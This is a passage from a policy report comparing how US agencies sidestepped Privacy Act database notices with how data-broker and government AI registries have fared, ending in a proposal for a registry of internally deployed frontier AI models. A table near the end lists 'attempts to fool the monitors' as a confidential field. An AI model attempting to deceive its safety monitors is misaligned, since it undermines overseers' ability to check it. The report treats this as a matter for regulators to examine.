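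The government told the justices that SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as possible noncitizens, or about one in 2,300. It also argued in Sauer's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) that the Privacy Act claims had no merit. So far one judge has found that the late notices broke the Act, and no higher court has decided the question.

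### Secure Flight, where the notice was wrong

In autumn 2004 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing Secure Flight, a system for comparing airline passengers' names with terrorist watch lists. It published notices in September and November describing the data it would use. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005) reported that a TSA contractor went beyond that description, collecting more than 100 million records from commercial data brokers, including names, birth dates and telephone numbers, without telling the public. The ACLU highlighted GAO's finding that TSA had said in its notices that it would not collect and store commercial records.

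TSA had a reasonable purpose, since many passengers share a name with someone on a watch list and additional data could help tell them apart. But the notices would have misled even the most attentive reader about the tests. GAO's director for homeland security, Cathleen Berrick, said in Nextgov's *Secure Flight increases privacy protections* (2005) that the notice "paints a very different picture from what they actually did". She added, "Clearly, they violated the Privacy Act."

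GAO found the discrepancy because it was already examining the tests for Congress. It raised its concerns with TSA on 10 June 2005, and TSA published corrected notices twelve days later. The revised description in TSA (2005) covers passenger records that the agency had enhanced with commercial data. An outsider could not have forced this correction by reading the Federal Register, because the missing facts were in the contractor's files.

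In December 2006, about a year and a half after GAO's finding, the DHS privacy office acknowledged that TSA had not complied with the law. It avoided the word "violate", according to American City & County's *DHS admits it did not follow privacy laws*. Route Fifty's *DHS* (2006) reports that TSA had by then suspended development of the system, partly because of privacy concerns.

### Buying the data instead of keeping it

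The Privacy Act covers contractors that run a system of records for an agency, which is why TSA was responsible for the records its contractor gathered. But a data broker that sells the same product to banks, landlords and the government is running its own business rather than a system for an agency. An official can type a name into the broker's website and read a detailed file, and the agency has no new system to announce. If the official saves the result, it may go into a case file that an old notice already covers.

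In 2006, GAO found that the Justice, Homeland Security and State departments and the Social Security Administration had spent about $30 million in the previous fiscal year on personal information from data brokers, mostly for law enforcement and counterterrorism. The agencies did not consistently disclose in their public notices that brokers were among their sources.

Agencies can get around the Act even more effectively with smartphone location data. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it paid for commercial location data from phones, including phones in the United States, and that its staff had searched the American data five times in two and a half years. Brokers usually sell these data under device codes rather than names, so an agency can argue that it doesn't retrieve them by a personal identifier either. Wyden learned about the searches because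 he asked, as no notice would have disclosed them.

Buying data this way is often lawful under the Privacy Act, but critics object, mainly because it lets the government get information it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Several states now require the brokers to register, but registration does not reveal which agencies buy from them.

### A programme whose existence was classified

The Privacy Act has no exemption for systems of records whose existence is classified. Its exemption for classified information covers the contents of the records, and the agency must still publish a basic notice that the system exists. In practice, an agency running a secret programme can avoid saying anything specific about it by deciding that the programme's records don't meet the definition of a "system of records", or that a general notice about its operations is enough. Nobody outside can test that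 decision.

The National Security Agency collected Americans' telephone records in bulk for more than a decade without the government publicly acknowledging it. The agency began in 2001 on the president's authority, and from 2006 it acted under orders from a court that meets in secret. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. USA Today reported on the collection in May 2006, but the government did not confirm it. In March 2013 Senator Wyden, who already knew the answer from classified briefings, publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir."

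The programme became public through a leak. Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, gave the Guardian a secret court order requiring a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records every day. The newspaper published the order on 5 June 2013, and the government then acknowledged the programme. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection, and Congress ended it later that year.

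That ruling concerned a surveillance statute, so whether the programme also broke the Privacy Act remains unsettled. A telephone number is arguably an identifying number that a company assigns to a person. If so, the agency had a system of records and should have described it. The episode is also relevant to proposals to report AI models only to officials, because members of the intelligence committees had received briefings for years, but those who objected could not tell voters what they objected to.

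### Why the penalties did not deter

No one appears to have been prosecuted for wilfully keeping a system of records without the required notice, an offence that carries a fine of up to $5,000. The Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974*, a guide to the case law, cites two criminal cases, which ended in a guilty plea in 1976 and an acquittal in 1997. Both concerned the Act's other offences. The guide may omit some cases, but a penalty that is rarely, if ever, imposed is unlikely to deter anyone.

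This is not surprising, because the Justice Department would have to prosecute an official of its own government, often for carrying out a policy that the official's superiors wanted. It would also have to prove that the official acted wilfully, which is difficult when an agency can point to an older notice, as the FBI's defenders did. The DHS analyses of SAVE are unusual because staff recorded the problem in writing, and the agency still ran the system for months before publishing a notice.

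People who sue an agency for damages must prove harm and wilful or intentional misconduct, and the Supreme Court has made it hard for them to win anything. The Act appears to promise at least $1,000 to anyone who succeeds. But in *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the court denied that minimum to a man who was distressed that the Labor Department had revealed his Social Security number, because he had not proved any actual damages.

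In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court narrowed the remedy further. The Social Security Administration had given a pilot's medical information to transport officials, which revealed that he had HIV. He sought compensation for emotional distress, but the court held that "actual damages" under the Privacy Act means financial loss. People whose records appear in an unannounced database can rarely show such a loss, so they will usually recover nothing.

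Plaintiffs have had more success asking courts to stop an agency. The Privacy Act expressly lets judges order an agency to correct a record or show it to the person concerned, but it doesn't mention orders to publish a notice. The government argued in the SAVE case that the Act's own remedies were the only ones available. Sooknanan disagreed, relying partly on a 1988 decision of the D.C. Circuit, and held that courts can grant other relief under the Administrative Procedure Act. If her reasoning survives the appeal, organisations will be able to challenge a missing notice without proving that anyone lost money.

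People who want to challenge a secret system in court have to know about it and find someone it affects. In February 2013, a little over three months before the Snowden leak, the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over a related surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. They lacked that evidence because the programme was secret.

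Court orders can also come too late. SAVE had operated in its new form for 13 months before Sooknanan set it aside, and her order was in force for only about three months before the Supreme Court suspended it. In June 2025, the justices had similarly let the Department of Government Efficiency, the team Elon Musk started, keep using Social Security records while a lawsuit continued (Totenberg's *The Supreme Court hands DOGE a victory in accessing Social Security information* (2025)). An agency that expects to keep its system running during a lawsuit has less reason to publish on time.

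### Which routes hid the most?

Classification hid the most, because the government concealed the programme itself as well as its contents and uses. Buying data from brokers ranks second. The brokers advertise openly and some of the contracts are public, but people can't tell which officials are reading their files. The definition of a system of records can also exempt files from the notice requirement. This ranks lower because people can request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and many of the excluded files are as mundane as the grant reviews in *Henke*.

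When agencies used the other routes, the public usually knew that the database existed. SAVE had been in the Federal Register for years before its expansion, and TSA had announced the Secure Flight tests. The agencies hid a new use or a new source of data, so a rule requiring them to disclose only a system's name would not have revealed either. Late notices rank above inaccurate ones here because the FBI's delay lasted about five years, whereas TSA corrected its notices within nine months. But a false notice may do more harm while it lasts, since readers have no reason to keep asking.

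| Rank | Route | Case | What the public could not see | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classification | NSA telephone records, 2001–2013 | The programme's existence, contents and uses | Unlawful under surveillance law; unsettled under the Privacy Act |
| 2 | Buying data | Four agencies' use of brokers, 2005 | Whose files officials read, and often that they used brokers at all | Often lawful, but controversial |
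| 3 | Definition | *Henke*, 1996 | Any official description of the records | Yes |
| 4 | Lateness | FBI face recognition, 2011–2016; SAVE, 2025 | A major new use, for about five years and five months respectively | GAO found a breach by the FBI; a judge found one in SAVE, now under appeal |
| 5 | Inaccuracy | Secure Flight, 2004–2005 | More than 100 million commercial records | No |
| 6 | Vagueness | *Britt*, 1989 | Which recipients actually received records | The notice usually is; the disclosure in *Britt* did not qualify as a routine use |
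| 7 | Exemption | National Crime Information Center, 2003 | People's own records and the sources behind them | Yes |

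## How well have later registries of data brokers and AI systems worked?

Later registries have mostly been incomplete, particularly where organisations could decide for themselves whether the rules applied. California's list of data brokers and the US government's list of its own AI uses have grown quickly since 2025. There is much less evidence that any registry has changed what organisations do.

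### Four states' lists of data brokers

A data broker is a company that collects and sells personal information people did not give it directly. Vermont opened the first US registry of data brokers in 2019, California followed in 2020, and Texas and Oregon opened theirs in 2024. Unlike the Privacy Act, these laws mainly cover private companies. A broker has to identify itself to the state and the public every year but doesn't have to list its databases, so the registries resemble New York's list of frontier AI developers.

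Nobody has a complete list of American data brokers, so EFF and the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025) compared the four state registries with each other. Using lists collected in early April 2025, they found 750 companies that had registered in at least one state, but each registry lacked hundreds of them.

| State | Brokers missing, out of 750 | Share of the 750 on the list |
|---|---|---|
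| California | 291 | 61% |
| Vermont | 309 | 59% |
| Oregon | 475 | 37% |
| Texas | 524 | 30% |

These gaps don't prove that anyone broke the law. A broker that deals only in data on Texans doesn't have to register in California, and a company that registered in Vermont in 2020 may have left the business since. The states also exempt different companies. In its letter to Oregon, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse says that California, Texas and Oregon exclude companies covered by two federal laws on credit reporting and financial privacy, while Vermont does not. Vermont's list still had slightly fewer of the 750 than California's, though this difference should make it the longest. Some brokers may hold no data on people in Vermont, which has a small population, but the large national ones presumably do.

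The comparison could also understate the problem, because a broker that has never registered anywhere is not on any of the lists.

### Fines and a deletion system in California

California has since strengthened its registry. Its privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, has begun to fine brokers that fail to register. Since January 2026 it has also run the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which lets Californians tell every registered broker to delete their data with a single request.

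Even before either change, a large number of brokers had apparently not registered in California, The Record reported in 2023. A broker that misses the 31 January deadline now owes $200 a day, plus the cost of the investigation, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers*. The annual registration fee is $6,000, so the fine exceeds it after 30 days.

In one early case, CalPrivacy sought a $46,000 fine against National Public Data, a Florida broker that registered 230 days late in 2024. By the time it registered, hackers had leaked a huge number of Social Security numbers from its files. In January 2026, CalPrivacy fined the financial data company S&P Global $62,600 for going 313 days without registration. S&P Global takes in that much in a few minutes, so the fine is unlikely to worry it, though the publicity might.

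DROP gives ordinary people a reason to care whether the list is complete, because one request goes to every broker on it. They don't have to read the registry or recognise any broker's name. White reports in *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement* that more than 242,000 Californians had submitted requests by the end of February. By July the number had passed 325,000, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). That is less than 1% of the state's population, but far more people than commented on the first Privacy Act notices.

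Since 1 August, brokers have had to download the requests at least every 45 days, match them against their records and report the result. With more than 600 active brokers, the first round would have involved almost 200 million checks if every broker complied.

California's list has also grown by about 30%. EFF's figures imply that it had 459 brokers in April 2025. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) put the number at a record of more than 580 in June 2026, and it passed 600 in July. The fines probably account for some of the increase. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP is now live* names failure to register as a focus of CalPrivacy's enforcement. But new companies may also have entered the market, and no study appears to have separated the two effects.

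DROP could also discourage brokers from registering, because a registered broker now has to process hundreds of thousands of requests, whereas an unregistered one can ignore them until the regulator finds it. The growth of the list suggests that this hasn't deterred many brokers so far.

It is too early to say how much data the brokers have deleted. Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026) reports that CalPrivacy planned to review their first 90 days of activity. From 2028, every broker must also have an independent audit every three years, according to the presentation *DROP Update*.

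### The US government's inventory of its own AI

In December 2020 President Trump ordered most federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI, and Congress later required this by law. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The other agencies had to post their first inventories by March 2022.

The Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) looked for these inventories that autumn. Of the 220 agencies that the order seemed to cover, 168 (76%) had published none. But the order didn't say whether an agency without any AI had to publish an empty inventory, so an agency with no inventory could have had no AI or could have ignored the order.

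To distinguish between these explanations, Lawrence and colleagues used an independent survey that had identified agencies using AI by 2019. It covered 49 of the agencies in their sample, of which 23 (47%) had no inventory. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had declared that it had no relevant uses of AI, but the survey had found at least one.

Even the published inventories had obvious gaps. The Department of Homeland Security's list left out the face recognition system that Customs and Border Protection uses on travellers, although the agency had a public website about it. The Energy Department listed 45 uses from three offices, while another office had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame vague instructions and a lack of technical expertise and committed leadership. They found little sign of the deliberate evasion that some agencies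 practised under the Privacy Act.

A year later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the inventories of 20 major agencies, which together listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five agencies gave full information about every use. The other 15 left out required details or got them wrong, and two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

The latest inventory, published by OMB in April 2026, lists 3,611 AI uses for 2025. About half were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, apparently because they start from different totals for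 2024.

Some of the growth came from changes in what agencies report. NASA's disclosed uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that its actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to include research and development projects. Agencies can generally leave out basic and applied research, unless the aim is to build something for their own use, and they have interpreted this exemption differently from year to year. Any registry that exempted research could leave it similarly unclear whether an AI company must report an unreleased model that it uses mainly for research.

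Agencies must provide more information about "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects, but they decide for themselves which uses qualify. The 2025 inventory lists 445 high-impact uses and 110 that agencies first presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the label if AI was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept it in similar cases. Brookings found that for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation, agencies left out some of the required information about how they manage the risks.

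The inventory may have influenced some agencies' behaviour. In April 2026, agencies had to bring certain high-impact uses of AI up to a minimum standard of risk management or stop using them. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around that time. Some added detail, which is what the rule was meant to achieve, but others removed the high-impact label. Readers of the inventory can't tell whether those removals were honest corrections or a way to avoid the standard.

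New York City also relies on agencies to report their own tools, and in March 2026 it documented a record number. But the state comptroller, who had criticised the city's oversight of AI in 2023, found in a follow-up audit that the city "still does not maintain a complete inventory", according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

### Britain's records of algorithms

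Britain's government publishes fewer entries with more detail. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which dates from 2021, covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. Each record has a plain-language summary for general readers and a longer section for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*.

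The standard started slowly. A parliamentary committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. That year the government promised to publish records by December for all tools within the standard's scope that departments had identified by March. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, reports that the government kept this promise and that there were 125 records by spring 2026.

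This doesn't establish full compliance, because the departments were working from a list they had drawn up themselves. The target also left out any tool that a department started using after March 2025 and the many public bodies attached to departments, even though the standard is mandatory for them too. Without an independent count of the tools in use, nobody can say how close 125 is to the number there should be. The American total can't serve as a benchmark because it includes research projects and office software that the British standard doesn't cover.

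### New York City's hiring law

New York City regulates private employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion. Since July 2023, these employers have had to hire an independent auditor to test the tools for bias every year, post a summary of the audit on their websites, and tell candidates about the tools. The city keeps no central list, so anyone who wants to know which employers use these tools has to search one website after another.

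For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

A missing audit didn't prove that an employer had broken the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and two companies could use identical software but only one might have to publish an audit. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law, falls outside it or doesn't use such tools, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did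 not apply to them. The law had at least one direct effect, as one company said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City while still using them elsewhere.

The published audits are probably not typical either. About 96% of the results Wright and colleagues examined were above the level at which federal regulators begin to suspect discrimination. But in a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Publishing a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer, whereas the fine for publishing nothing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, and only if the city finds out.

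New York City was not good at detecting possible violations of its AI hiring law. When the state comptroller tested the city's enforcement, 75% of test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set.

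*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a more determined search, which took hundreds of hours and had found only 116 audits by November 2024. They covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may be outside the law's scope. Employers or auditors sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results disappeared unless somebody had saved a copy.

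A central register would have made the audits easier to find and preserve, but null compliance would have remained a problem because employers would still have decided for themselves whether they belonged on it.

Australia has had similar trouble with a requirement that applies to government agencies rather than private employers. Since February 2025, agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI, but many of these are hard to find or uninformative, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) from ADM+S, an Australian research centre.

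### The EU's database and China's filings

Besides requiring notification of powerful general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Companies must register a high-risk system before putting it on the market, and public authorities must register before using one. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

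Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the database that holds fewer details and that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The Privacy Act is more open, since it requires a public notice even for the CIA's databases.

The AI Act also partly addresses null compliance. A company must register a system that falls into one of the listed high-risk categories even if it decides that the system poses no significant risk. Outsiders can then see that the company has claimed an exemption and question the claim. The Commission proposed abolishing this requirement in November 2025, but the EU's legislators kept it when they agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Because of the delay, nobody can judge yet how well the database works.

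Since March 2022, China has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They must do so within ten working days of starting to offer the service. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, publishes each algorithm's name and a short description, but keeps each company's security self-assessment confidential.

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services of this kind to the public have also had to file them and undergo a security assessment. The regulator had listed 346 such services by the end of March 2025. It also tells providers to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so a customer or competitor can spot a product that lacks one. In practice the filing works like a licence. Companies can't safely launch without it, so they have a strong reason to complete it. The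 same power helps the government censor what the services produce, so the system's apparent success is not a simple argument for copying it.

China's rules on generative AI do not apply to companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. They would not require a company to file a model that only its own staff use, however powerful the model is.

### What makes a registry more complete

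Nobody has shown that any of these registries is complete, but some have done better than others, and their designs help explain why.

| Registry | What triggers the duty | Penalty for staying off the list | How outsiders can find omissions | Who has a reason to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's data brokers | Selling data on people without a direct relationship | $200 a day | Other states' lists | Anyone who wants their data deleted |
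| US inventory of AI | Any use of AI, with unclear exceptions | No fine | Independent surveys and GAO audits | Researchers, reporters and Congress |
| British records | A tool's influence on the public, as departments judge it | No fine | No independent count | Mainly specialists |
| New York City's hiring audits | An employer's own view of how much a tool matters | Up to $1,500 a day for each violation | Searches of employers' websites | Job applicants, in theory |
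| EU database, from December 2027 | Sale, or use by a public authority | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Entries for claimed exemptions | Unknown |
| Chinese filings | Offering a covered service to the public | Fines, or suspension of the service | Filing numbers on products | Customers and competitors |

A clear rule about who must disclose seems to matter more than a large fine. New York City's maximum fine is more than seven times California's daily fine, but the city's law has produced few disclosures because employers can easily conclude that it doesn't apply to them. A regulator can't fine a company for failing to register unless it can show that the company was required to.

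Requiring an answer from organisations that have nothing to report also helps. In 2022 only five of 41 federal agencies had published a required plan for regulating AI, and researchers couldn't find out which agencies the rule covered. A later rule made agencies publish either a plan for complying with new AI standards or a written statement that they didn't use the kinds of AI in question, so an agency that had published neither by the deadline had clearly not complied. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the implementation of federal AI leadership and compliance mandates* reports that 19 of the 24 largest agencies published their plans by the deadline, and the other five within several weeks. The wording of the rule doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the two rules asked for different documents and the government was taking AI more seriously by then.

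An independent source can reveal omissions from a registry even if it is incomplete or out of date. Lawrence and colleagues used a survey that was about three years old and still identified 23 agencies that should probably have published an inventory. The data broker lists were all incomplete, but each exposed gaps in the others. Without such a source, as with the British records, nobody can check a government's claim that it has met its target.

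People also need a reason to consult a registry. Few had reason to read the general registers of data processing that the EU abolished in 2018, and California's data broker registry was little more interesting when it opened. Hundreds of thousands of people now depend on California's registry because their deletion requests reach only the companies listed in it.

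## What could a registry of internally deployed models realistically require?

A workable registry would require a few large developers to publish a short entry for each frontier model soon after staff start using it for real work. A regulator would get a longer, confidential entry and the power to check it. No country has tried this, so the thresholds and deadlines have to come from judgment, existing proposals for AI, and what went wrong with older registries.

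### How far the comparison with databases holds

A notice about a federal database mainly served the people whose records were in it, because it let them know they could ask to see their files and correct them. The readers of a notice about an internal AI model would be legislators, regulators, reporters, the company's staff and its competitors, who would have no files to correct. Somebody therefore needs the power to demand more information about the model. For example, a regulator could have the right to obtain the safety case for any listed model within 14 days. Maheshwari and colleagues would give a company the same amount of time to replace a safety case that no longer holds.

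A public entry for an AI model also has to be much shorter than the Social Security Administration's notices about its databases, because the developer's competitors can read it. The agency had no rivals who could learn from its notices, so Congress could require a long description of each database at little risk.

Models also change faster than databases did. Kwon and Casper describe how one internal system can "fork" into variants for different jobs, which then develop separately. Under the Privacy Act, an agency publishes a new notice when it revises a system. If AI companies had to publish a notice for every change, some would be doing so every week.

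But there are far fewer models to list. Agencies had announced 6,723 systems by the end of 1975. If ten developers each registered one new model a month, the list would gain 120 entries a year, few enough for one official or reporter to read them all.

The history of evasion is probably the most useful part of the comparison, because AI companies could use most of the same methods.

### What counts as one model?

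A registry could list every checkpoint, every model or every family of models. Listing every checkpoint would be the most complete but least useful option, because developers save snapshots throughout training and never use most of them. Readers would have to pick out the important entries from hundreds of trivial ones, as they did with the first Privacy Act notices. Listing families would take companies very little effort, but Anthropic could build new models without changing its entry for "Claude", so the registry wouldn't reveal them.

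Registering individual models makes sense, as long as there is a rule for when a changed model needs a new entry. A registry could adapt the test that Maheshwari and colleagues propose for risk reports, and require a new entry only when a new version is more capable or riskier than the last one the company registered.

"More capable" needs a numerical threshold, or companies will decide for themselves what it means. Anthropic could use its own capabilities index. If it had to update an entry after every three-point gain, it would file about ten updates a year at the pace METR estimated in November. Measuring gains from the last registered version would also cover Kwon and Casper's example of a system that changes a little every day, because the small gains would eventually add up to three points.

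This rule has drawbacks. The company would run the tests itself and might choose tests on which a new version barely improved. Developers without an index of their own would need a shared one, and any index becomes less reliable as models reach the maximum scores on its benchmarks. A regulator would have to review the number every year or so.

A registry could list variants with fewer safeguards, such as helpful-only versions, as extra lines under the main model's entry. These variants may be riskier than the main model, but a separate entry for each would make the registry harder to follow.

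### Which companies and models should it cover?

Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's law for years. The state laws' duties on internal use depend on revenue, so they can miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Anthropic's framework for federal legislation would avoid this by also counting spending. According to Quartz (2026), the framework's mandatory testing rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. ARI's blueprint sets a lower spending threshold of $100 million a year on training. The lower threshold seems better for a registry, because a short entry costs much less than a programme of safety tests.

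There are three plausible ways to decide which of a company's models belong on the list:

- **Computing power.** Auditors can check a threshold such as 10^26 operations against records of the training run. However, a company can train a small model to imitate a larger one, and the result may be very capable while staying under the threshold.
- **Capability above the company's best public model.** This test is closest to what the public wants to know, and Anthropic (2026) also takes capability as its starting point, with revenue and spending tests to capture very large developers. But the company would grade its own models.
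- **Number of staff users.** The company's access logs would settle this quickly. But a headcount misses the case that worries people most, in which three engineers supervise thousands of copies of a model doing AI research.

A combination would work better than any one of these. A covered company could register every model that it uses for privileged tasks and that either took more than 10^26 operations to train or is more capable than its best public model. The computing threshold would catch most frontier models without argument over test scores, and the capability test would catch small but strong ones. For models already on sale, a link to the system card would be enough.

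Companies with nothing to report should have to say so. If every covered developer had to file a statement each quarter, even if only to say "we use no model of this kind", a missing statement would be a clear violation. That would avoid the "null compliance" that weakens New York City's hiring law, where a missing report can mean either that an employer broke the law or that it had nothing to report.

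### When does the duty start?

A registration deadline counted from the end of training could start too late, although a company can usually date that point. It would have started too late for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were already using widely while it was still in development. A company that keeps retraining an internal model could also claim that training had never ended.

A duty to register a model once most staff can use it would be easy to apply. METR used that date for Anthropic's internal models, so at least one company can supply it. But a small research team might have had the model for months by then, and a company could delay registration indefinitely by limiting access to just under half its staff.

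The first use for privileged work fits the purpose best. It is also close to how Stix and colleagues describe internal deployment, which they associate with privileged access and valuable uses such as automating AI research. But the date is hard to prove, because someone might try a snapshot on a real bug without thinking of it as deployment, and nobody outside would know.

Anthropic's practice suggests that some internal models have a natural moment for reporting, although Charnock and colleagues doubt this because the models change continuously. A company that formally reviews a model before giving staff access creates a dated record of its decision, which an auditor can find later. The reporting deadline could therefore run from the day the company approved the model for internal work, or from the model's first privileged task if that came sooner.

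A company could respond by skipping the review and keeping poor records. The measurable trigger that Kwon and Casper suggest would make a good backstop. Once the company had used a certain amount of computing power to run the model, it would have to register the model, no matter what it called the work.

Companies should not have to register a snapshot that staff try for a week and then abandon. But if the deadline were 15 days of use and the count restarted with every snapshot, a company could switch snapshots every two weeks and never register anything. The count should therefore cover all versions of the same model.

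### What should an entry say?

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* already proposes that developers describe their security programmes to the public in general terms and share the details with a government agency on request. With a public list of models, the agency would know what to ask for.

An entry could divide the information as follows, using many of the questions that Charnock and colleagues suggest:

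| Field | Public entry | Confidential entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, and a name or neutral label for the model | Code names, versions and variants |
| Dates | Start of internal use; date of filing | End of training; when each group of staff got access |
| Availability | Whether anyone outside the company can use it | Who those outsiders are |
| Use | Broad types of work, such as AI research or coding | Exact workflows, and how long the model works without human steering |
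| Capability | Relation to public models, after a delay | Test scores |
| Controls | Whether the company reviewed the model before staff used it | The safety case, and attempts to fool the monitors |
| Access | Nothing | Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |
| Omissions | What the company has withheld, and until when | The withheld facts |

The rows for identity, dates and availability disclose only that a model exists, and the later rows go further. The type of work is probably worth including from the start, because if the registry listed only names, companies could hide a new use behind a familiar name, as agencies did. A large developer may tick every type of work for every model, which would reveal little, though the company could no longer deny using the model for AI research.

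Charnock and colleagues did not estimate how much work reporting would take. Once a company had compiled its inventory of models, the public entry might take an hour or two. The confidential entry would take much longer, but large developers must already summarize their assessments of these risks for California, and can draw on that work.

### Delays, redactions and exemptions

Officials could receive an entry as soon as use begins, and the public version could follow 15 days later. Comparisons with public models are more sensitive and could wait longer. Charnock and colleagues leave the length of their "short delay" open, but 90 days would be a reasonable maximum.

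The public entry contains so little that a company should rarely need to redact it. If the model's name would reveal a product plan, the company could use a label, as Anthropic did with "Model 2". Redaction matters more in reports about the model, and METR's experience shows that outside review of redactions helps but has limits. METR (2025) read the redacted and unredacted versions of an Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. In its review of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. For its heavily redacted November assessment, METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the hidden information.

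A registry could copy the better parts of this arrangement. A reviewer who has seen everything would state publicly whether the redactions change the conclusions, and the company could not edit that statement. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer, but they would know how much they were relying on that trust.

Some exemptions are reasonable. A company that has just discovered an attempt to steal a model, for example, might want to delay listing it. But exemptions tend to become permanent unless somebody has to renew them, so each one could lapse after 60 days unless the regulator approved an extension in writing. While an exemption lasted, the public list would show a numbered placeholder, such as "one entry withheld until 1 June". This would be a modest requirement for a private company, since even the CIA has to publish a notice for its exempt databases.

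### Closing the old escape routes

Each of the ways in which agencies got around the ban on secret databases has a likely counterpart in AI.

| Route, with a privacy case | Likely form in AI | Rule to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification: NSA telephone records | A lab runs a model for a government customer and calls its existence secret | Publish a numbered placeholder, and show the full entry to officials with security clearance |
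| Buying data: commercial brokers | An affiliate or partner runs the model, and the lab buys its output | Cover affiliates, and any model to which the company has access that the public lacks |
| Definition: *Henke* | The company calls a working model a "test version" or research prototype | Start the duty with real work, whatever the label, and give research no general exemption |
| Lateness: FBI face recognition and SAVE | The company describes a new model as an update of a listed one | Measure each version against the last registered one, and charge daily fines after the deadline |
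| Inaccuracy: Secure Flight | The entry mentions coding while the model also trains its successor | Make an officer sign the entry, and let auditors compare it with usage logs |
| Vagueness: *Britt* | One entry for "research models" covers dozens of systems | Require one entry per model, with fixed answers instead of free text |
| Exemption: National Crime Information Center | The company claims a trade secret indefinitely | Make every exemption expire |

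The "test version" label is likely to be the most common of these, partly because it will often be partly true. Kwon and Casper note that a model can do useful work while the company is still using that work to improve it. A rule that exempted testing would have to define it narrowly, for example as running a model on tasks whose results are used only to evaluate the model. The exemption would no longer apply if an engineer kept code the model wrote during a "test".

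Affiliates are harder to deal with, because a company might train a model in one subsidiary, run it in another and do its research in a third. It might also rent a rival's unreleased model under a private contract. A registry could cover these cases by requiring everyone with special access to a model to register it. Some models would appear twice, but that would do no harm. Location is a bigger problem. New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a company could try to avoid the law by developing and using a model elsewhere. A state that tried to regulate models used only in other states would probably face a lawsuit, but a federal law could cover any developer that does business in the country.

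Government secrecy would be the hardest loophole to close. An intelligence agency could insist that even a placeholder entry revealed too much, and the regulator might be unable to refuse. The registry could instead publish a yearly total of classified entries rather than list them as they arise. But the government that wrote this rule would also have a reason to break it, as was the case with the Privacy Act.

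### How could anyone find a missing model?

Anthropic's voluntary reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Companies would also choose what to include in a registry, unless someone else could look for omissions. A model's existence is easier to verify than its safety, though, and several imperfect methods together could make a large omission risky for the company.

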